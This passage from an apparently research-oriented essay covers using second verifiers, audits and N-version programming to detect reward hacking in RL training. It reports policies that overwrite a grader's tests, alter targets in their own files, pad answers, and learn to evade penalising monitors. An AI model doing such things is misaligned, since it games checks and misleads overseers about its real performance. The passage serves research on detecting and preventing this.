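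Salako and Strigini also question whether complete isolation is always best. If one team finds an error in the specification and the manager corrects it for everyone, each version becomes more reliable, but the correction may spread one mistaken reading to all the teams. Developers who compare two graders face the same trade-off. Changing one grader to match the other either removes a bug or copies it, so they need to decide which verdict was right before they change the code.

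### Inputs that a policy has selected

These models assume that each input occurs with a fixed frequency. A grader's inputs are the policy's outputs, and training makes the outputs that the training grader accepts more common. The rate at which two graders err together before training is therefore a poor guide to s, the share of the training grader's false positives on the trained policy's outputs that a second grader also accepts.

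Suppose θ is 0.5 on 2% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and all the errors are false positives. Before training, each grader wrongly accepts 1% of outputs, and both wrongly accept 0.5%. If training raises the share of outputs that the training grader wrongly accepts to 40%, without favouring any of its errors over the others, a second grader will make half of the same errors on average. The second grader will then wrongly accept at least 20% of outputs, up from 1% before training.

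That average covers all the second graders someone might have written. If the policy settles on a single exploit, a particular second grader with fixed rules may always accept it or always reject it. The developer would then see either 40% or 0% repeatedly, so a good average over many possible bugs offers little reassurance about the one the policy finds.

In the 1986 data, the result depends heavily on which versions are paired. Version 25 failed on 97 inputs, and version 3 failed on 94 of those. Version 3 would therefore have caught only three of version 25's failures, even though it was right on 99.77% of all inputs. Version 25 would have been a good check on version 3, because it shared only 94 of version 3's 2,297 failures. Version 24 failed on 260 inputs, and none of the nine Virginia versions failed on any of them. The inputs were random, so these percentages are not estimates of s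 in training, but they show that one program can be a useful check on another even when the reverse is untrue.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Writing a second version used to take about as much work as writing the first. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run code with little supervision, have made extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to agents built on 23 models and asked each for three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. The same kind of 200-case entry test was passed by 48 of the 69 attempts. They then ran those 48 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

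More than half of the versions (27) never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The ratio of observed to expected joint failures is smaller than in 1986, but one very faulty version accounts for most of the expected 115. Within each language, two or more versions failed together on 419 inputs, compared with between 3 and 24 expected.

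Using different programming languages did little to stop versions from failing on the same inputs. In 146 pairs of versions written in different languages, both versions failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Of the 158 pairs from different agent systems in which both versions failed at least once, 87 had exactly the same failing inputs.

The main shared fault was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. If two points are 2 units apart and the third lies 0.1 units from their midpoint, all three fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through them can have a radius of about 5. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems too generous to the agents in this case, because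 the condition is whether the points fit inside a circle, and the mistake is one of geometry. Ron and colleagues did find an ambiguity in how to compare angles after rounding, where a version that disagreed with the reference program was not clearly wrong.

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and had each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single versions to 130.99 for groups, and 11,844 of the groups had no failures. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

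Those figures are weaker evidence than they appear to be. The vote is always correct in a group with two flawless versions, and 10,296 of the groups contained at least two of the 27 flawless versions. One version also caused 56% of all individual failures. Without it, the mean for single versions would be about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. The 5,452 groups that failed averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419. Voting removed isolated faults very well but hardly helped when two members of a group had the same fault.

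### What model, language and prompt contribute

We can't learn much about other tasks from a single specification with one dominant fault. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming-contest problems, using twelve models, five languages and three kinds of prompt. One prompt only asked for a solution, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third asked for an unconventional approach. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 further tests per problem.

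On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than independence predicts. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, 71.8% did. This matters for graders because a policy's exploits may well be unusual outputs that the graders' developers did not have in mind.

Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. To separate the effect of diversity from the quality of the programs, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much voting would have helped if failures had been independent, and what share of that gain the groups achieved. For groups of three, the shares were:

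| Feature | Same for all three programs | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most. Changing the programming language helped less, and asking for an unusual solution made almost no difference. A developer who wants an AI-written second grader should therefore start by changing the model. The same model may well repeat its earlier reading of the task, even when it writes in another language.

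Even mixed groups achieved less than half of the possible gain. The pair of models with the least similar failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 in groups of three. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, slightly below GPT-OSS alone at 0.98. The study did not include the largest models, and it used contest problems, which have unusually precise specifications. Nogueira and colleagues argue that vaguer real-world tasks would probably produce even more shared failures.

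The researchers also read about 650 partly correct programs to find out why they failed. On one problem about how values connect on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignored where the values were. Nogueira and colleagues regard this as an illusion of diversity, and the models did share a flawed approach. But programs that fail on different tests also disagree on those tests, so comparing their outputs could still reveal the shared fault.

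### Voting for an answer and looking for disagreements

A voting system needs most of its versions to be right, while a system that only looks for disagreements needs just one, as long as it has a safe way to respond when the versions disagree. Knight and Leveson give two examples from the 1980s. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs for its slats and flaps, and if their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

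An evaluator who compares two graders can read the outputs on which they disagree. In the example where θ is 0.5 on 2% of inputs, a vote among three versions is no more accurate than a single version, but comparing two versions exposes half of the first version's errors. The comparison also flags an equal number of inputs on which only the second version is wrong, so the first version is right in half of the disagreements. Adding a weak version can make a vote less accurate, but in a comparison it mainly increases the number of outputs to read.

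Agreement between versions is much less informative than disagreement. Some supporters of N-version programming proposed testing safety software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming the output was correct whenever they agreed. Knight and Leveson objected that this would miss every shared error. A low rate of disagreement between two graders likewise does not rule out shared bugs, particularly after training has concentrated the policy's outputs on a few exploits.

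Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, are a more encouraging case. According to Regehr's blog, a research group found and reported about 300 bugs in C compilers by generating random programs, compiling each with several compilers and comparing the results. The group never saw two independent compilers produce the same wrong result. A reader pointed out that a bug common to all the compilers would never show up as a disagreement. Regehr agreed and said the only remedy was to add more compilers. But this doesn't explain why the group never saw just two compilers in a larger set share a wrong result, since the others would have exposed it.

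Regehr's explanation is that most of these bugs were deep inside the optimiser, the part that makes the compiled program faster. Each compiler represents code differently there, and the problems its developers solve have little to do with the wording of the C standard. In the 1986 experiment, more of the difficulty came from the specification, so programmers were more likely to make similar mistakes. Regehr's group did not test the obscure parts of the standard, where he thought shared errors were possible. If the explanation also holds for graders, two graders are more likely to share a mistake about which answers the task allows than a fault in memory handling.

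## Running a second verifier alongside training

The programs in the 1986 experiment and the compilers that Regehr's group tested ran on inputs that nobody had chosen to exploit their bugs. A second verifier keeps that advantage only while its verdicts do not influence training.

| Use | What the second verdict changes | Pressure on the second verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Nothing in the run | None from training |
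| Stopping or filtering | Which runs, checkpoints or training examples the developer keeps | Some, and more with each round of selection |
| Correcting the reward | The reward for individual outputs | Direct, because outputs that pass both verifiers earn the most |

The panel that regraded rubric answers for Mahmoud and colleagues only measured.

To compare the three uses, suppose a policy could exploit the training grader in ten equally easy ways, and a second grader catches eight of them. If the second grader is only used for measurement, training doesn't favour the two exploits it misses, so it detects hacking in about 80% of the runs where hacking occurs. If the developer discards every run it flags, the remaining hacking runs all use the two missed exploits, but training didn't make any run more likely to use them. If the second grader's rejection also cancels the reward, only those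 two exploits still earn reward. There may be much less hacking, but the second grader accepts all that remains, so s, the share of the training grader's exploited false positives that the second grader also accepts, is 1.

Experiments with penalties support this. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that a small model learned to evade the monitors that penalised it, and that monitors with a stronger influence on training suppressed more hacking but also led to more evasion.

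### Discarding failed runs or training on the test

The post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses a numerical example to compare filtering policies with a test and training them to pass it. It concerns tests for AI systems with unwanted aims, but the arithmetic also applies to policies that may be hacking a grader. Suppose 10 of 100 training runs would produce a sound policy, and a test passes 90% of sound policies and 10% of unsound ones. Nine sound and nine unsound policies then pass, so half of the passing policies are sound. Now suppose the developer adds a training penalty for failing the test, and a small change is enough to make any unsound policy pass. Almost every run will then pass, and only about 10% of the passing policies will be sound.

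The 50% figure assumes that the developer picks runs at random until one passes. In practice, developers learn from failed runs and often keep the highest-scoring run instead of the first one that passes, which can overfit the test, according to the post. One commenter adds that real training methods tend to succeed or fail together, so further attempts may help less than they do in the example.

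A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that the penalty might also change how many runs are sound. By Bayes' rule:

odds of sound after passing = odds of sound before the test × P(pass if sound) ÷ P(pass if unsound)

In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the test multiplies them by 9, so filtering gives 50% sound runs. Training on the test may reduce that factor to 1, which makes the test useless. But if training also raises the share of sound runs from 10% to, say, 60%, the developer still does better than by filtering. The developer would need another measurement to know this had happened.

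### Training with an exact checker in the background

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* used its second verifier for measurement and chose a task on which that verifier could be exact. The task is to explain the decisions of gates, which are sets of rules that allow or block an action, such as a software agent's use of a tool. Each gate takes ten features as input, including the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. The features' values have 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can compute the decision for each. It can then list every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a set of features, none superfluous, whose values settle the decision whatever the other features are.

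The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, had to name the features behind a decision. Precision is the share of the named features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the response names. The true score subtracts penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision from F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Suppose a case has one minimal reason, made up of three features, and the response names those three and five others. Recall is 1, precision is 3/8 and F1 is about 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the named features are sufficient for the decision would give this response full marks.

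The researchers trained copies of the model for 150 steps, each with a different verifier, while the exact checker scored every output. They then tested the copies on 96 decisions from four gates held out of training. The starting model's true score was 0.731. Ranges in the table cover two runs.

| Verifier used as the reward | Its own score at the end of training | True score on new gates |
|---|---|---|
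| Exact checker | 0.89–0.93 | 0.84–0.91 |
| Checks only that the named features are sufficient | 0.99–1.00 | 0.64–0.67 |
| Checks only recall | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Checks only the decision | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.35–0.52 | 0.65–0.68 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.46–0.62 | 0.84–0.88 |

With the sufficiency verifier, the policy learned to pad its answers. In one run, the number of features it named rose from 5.1 to 8.6. The verifier that checked only the decision gave whole groups the same reward, because nearly every response stated the right decision. As a result, the policy had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

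The paper calls a verifier optimistic if it scores responses above their true value on average, and pessimistic if it scores them below. For the same amount of misranking, meaning how often a verifier scores the worse of two responses higher, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). Pessimistic verifiers could still do serious damage. With the two that misread 15% and 30% of features, true scores ended about as low as with the sufficiency verifier. But a developer without the exact checker would have seen poor scores from these two and had reason to investigate, whereas the optimistic verifiers gave near-perfect scores.

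The size of the effect is uncertain. Training with the sufficiency verifier lowered the true score by an average of 0.218 compared with training on the exact checker. The researchers then rewrote the training code in a different framework and trained with the sufficiency verifier in ten more runs, varying the model and other settings. The true score was lower in every run, but only by 0.017 to 0.096. They tested several explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it. As with the verifiers, a second implementation, this time of the training code, exposed a result that depended on the first.

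The exact checker was also not fully independent of most of the faulty verifiers, because it used the same program to find which features a response named. If that program misread a response, the checker and those verifiers would have made the same mistake. The researchers used a language model, but not people, to check the program.

Reporting precision and recall separately can reveal padding that even an exact F1 score hides. On 14 real access policies, the padding model had the highest F1 of all the models tested, 0.779, because naming nearly everything happens to score well on those policies. Its recall was 0.965, but its precision of 0.702 tied for the lowest.

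### What correctness labels add to the training record

Few tasks have an exact checker for every output. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone isn't enough to detect hacking reliably. They also asked what else the record leaves undetermined, assuming that the training verifier never rejects a correct response. Under that assumption, every rejected response is wrong, but the record doesn't show which accepted responses are wrong.

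Even if a developer knows that some accepted responses are hacks, for any accepted response there is a situation consistent with the record in which a program relying only on the record mislabels it at least half the time. Such a program can't safely correct training either. Suppose there are two groups of accepted responses, A and B, and the record is consistent with either group being correct and the other hacked. An update that makes B less likely reduces hacking if B is hacked, but reduces correct responses if B is correct. These are worst-case results. A developer who knows something about the task can often rule out one of the situations, but that knowledge comes from outside the record.

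An audit supplies such knowledge by labelling an accepted response as correct or wrong. Moya and colleagues use the labels to change the update itself:

1. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, made up of correct responses c and hacks h, so p = c + h. Ordinary training moves the model's parameters in the direction g that raises p fastest.
2. The audits identify some of the hacks. Let a be the direction that raises the probability of those hacks fastest. Moving against a makes them less likely, but could also make correct responses less likely.
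3. To prevent this, the method removes the part of a that lies along g. The correction is u = −λ(a − (a·g ÷ g·g) g), where λ sets its strength.
4. Since u is at right angles to g, a small step along u leaves p unchanged. Any probability that the hacks lose must therefore go to correct responses.

They tried this on the digit-replacement task, where ordinary training had left only 2.2% of responses correct. The figure was 97.2% when every accepted response was audited and 95.2% when a random quarter were.

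The task suited a small sample because the hint in every prompt encouraged the same hack, and a quarter of the responses contained plenty of examples. A rare trick, or many different ones, might need far more labels. The method also relies on correct labels, and the guarantee in step 4 fails if the verifier rejects some correct responses.

Simulations of a simpler decision problem suggest that audits should start early. When hacks made up 10% of accepted responses at the start, correctness rose throughout ordinary training. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. Hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so an increase in hacking can lead to further increases.

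### Choosing which outputs to check

Random audits can waste a resource-intensive check on outputs that barely affect training. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to allocate a limited audit budget better. The experiments use two coding tasks, each with a lightweight grader that a policy can fool and a stronger one that runs only on outputs the lightweight one accepts. The first task uses LeetCode programming problems. Its lightweight grader runs a function named `run_tests` if the response defines one, so a response can replace the tests with its own. This is closer to tampering than to an ordinary grader bug. The stronger grader runs the problem's real tests.

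The method ranks groups by number of accepted responses and checks whole groups, fewest first, until it has used its budget, a fixed fraction of all accepted responses. It uses this order because of how training calculates advantages: an uncaught hack influences the model most when few other responses in its group pass. In a group of 16 responses, a single accepted response has an advantage of 3.75, compared with 1.68 each when four are accepted and 0.56 each when twelve are.

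The penalty matters as much as the selection. An accepted response earns 3.5 in this task and an ordinary failure earns 0.5. In a group with four hacks and twelve failures, if the strong grader only reduces the hacks' reward to 0.5, all 16 responses have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues instead give caught hacks −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it. Each hack's advantage before normalisation then changes from +2.25 to −2.25, so training discourages the trick as strongly as it would have encouraged it.

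Training started from a version of Qwen3-4B that already hacked on about a quarter of its outputs, and continued for 40 more steps with a budget of 33%. The results cover three runs of each method and one run without checks.

| Outputs given the strong check | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single accepted outputs at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest accepted outputs first | Near zero |

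The successful method also used about half as many checks as either random method, because the number of accepted outputs fell as hacking disappeared. It still worked in both runs with a 20% budget, but with a 10% budget more than 40% of outputs were still hacks. With the milder penalty of 0.5, checking the eight groups with the fewest accepted outputs at each step left 46% of outputs as hacks.

Removing the hacks did not make the model noticeably better at LeetCode. The share of hacks on new problems was roughly 50–60% when the researchers chose groups at random and below 1% when they chose them by number of accepted outputs, but accuracy on those problems was about the same.

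In the second task, Countdown-Code, the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, and can cheat by changing the target in its own file. The method used 28% as many checks as checking every accepted output, and its accuracy stayed within about two points. Checking a random sample of outputs and enlarging the penalty to compensate for those left unchecked also suppressed hacking, but accuracy ended 6 to 12 points lower. On average, that approach gives the same reward as checking everything, so the lower accuracy probably came from the extra noise in individual updates.

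Li and colleagues used the same strong grader to penalise hacks and to count them, so their "near zero" count relies on the standard the policy was trained against. Another measure, which doesn't depend on the strong grader's verdict, supports the result. After training with their method, fewer than 0.4% of LeetCode outputs defined their own tests, compared with 84–95% after random group checks. But this measure detects only the trick the researchers already knew about, and they warn that training would push a policy towards any hacks the strong grader misses. A developer who adopts their method needs a third verifier, kept out of training, to measure the outcome.

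### The separate checks in IFBench

Instruction-following benchmarks provide a well-documented example of separate checks for training and evaluation. IFEval, a popular one, uses short Python functions to check 25 kinds of constraint on a response, such as a length limit. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues suspected that models had overfitted to those 25 (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025). They wrote 58 new kinds for a benchmark, IFBench, and 29 others for training, each with its own checking function.

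The training functions and IFBench's test functions check different constraints, so they are not independent implementations of the same check. If a training function miscounts sentences, no IFBench function recounts them for the same constraint. IFBench still offers some protection, because a trick that exploits a bug in one training function raises the benchmark score only if it also works on a test function. That might happen if both functions used the same faulty routine to split text into words.

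Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on IFEval's constraints and their own new training constraints. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, and its score on IFBench, which tests unseen constraints, rose from 25.5 to 44.6. The large gain on IFBench is good evidence that the model had learned more than how to fool particular functions.

Yet both sets of functions accept responses that satisfy a constraint and ignore the task. One prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices and required certain words in the answer. The trained model repeated those words over and over. GPT-4.1, a different kind of verifier, detected the general problem. When it scored how well responses answered the prompts without their constraints, the trained model scored lower than the original. On AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge general helpfulness, the score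 fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

The researchers then corrected the reward with another grader, a separate reward model that scored the overall quality of each response that satisfied a constraint. The response gained 1 point if its score was above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30. Neither GPT-4.1 nor AlpacaEval had supplied the reward, so AlpacaEval could still serve as a separate measure of the correction.

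### Who writes, sees and replaces the second verifier

Public accounts from a few open projects answer some practical questions about keeping verifiers separate, but they do not show what the largest laboratories do internally.

The same team wrote IFBench's test functions and the training functions. Some constraints came from users outside the team, which brings in other people's ideas of what to test, but the same programmers could still repeat a mistake in both sets. Pyatkin and colleagues explain how they kept the constraints in the two sets separate, but not which text-processing libraries the functions share. Such questions are harder for outsiders to answer when the code is private. *LIFT* (2026), a later instruction-following benchmark, notes that the developers of AdvancedIF, another such benchmark, have kept their verifier and training code private.

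IFBench's verification functions are public, so any developer can train on them, and a model's IFBench score is a held-out measurement only if its developer has not trained on them. Publication also encourages reuse. Liquid AI runs the official IFBench functions for its own leaderboard, so a bug in them would affect its scores too. It adds some processing and uses the benchmark's loose mode. In this mode, a response passes if all its constraints hold under any one of eight versions of the text, such as one without the opening line. This avoids rejecting good answers because of harmless surrounding text, but a false positive on any of the eight versions can pass a bad answer.

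Each study settles disagreements between graders by a fixed rule. Mahmoud and colleagues require a unanimous rejection from their panel, and Li and colleagues always follow the strong grader. Fixed rules suit an experiment because nobody can adjust them to improve the result. But they don't show which grader was wrong, so a developer who wants to repair a grader still has to read some of the disputed outputs.

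*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* advises checking the reward on tasks outside training, since its leaky tests inflated scores only on the training tasks. Checking there shows whether the policy has learned a general trick. Training outputs are also worth running through the second verifier, because they contain the code that the faulty tests wrongly rewarded.

A second verifier can become outdated even if the policy never trains on it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, so its accuracy at the start of training would have been a poor guide to its accuracy at the end. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on a small reasoning model, warns that verifier quality matters more as a model nears the top of a benchmark. It also describes using the current policy to refilter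 the training questions between major stages. The breaks between those stages would be a convenient time to test the second verifier on a fresh sample of the policy's outputs labelled by people, and to replace it if its errors have grown.
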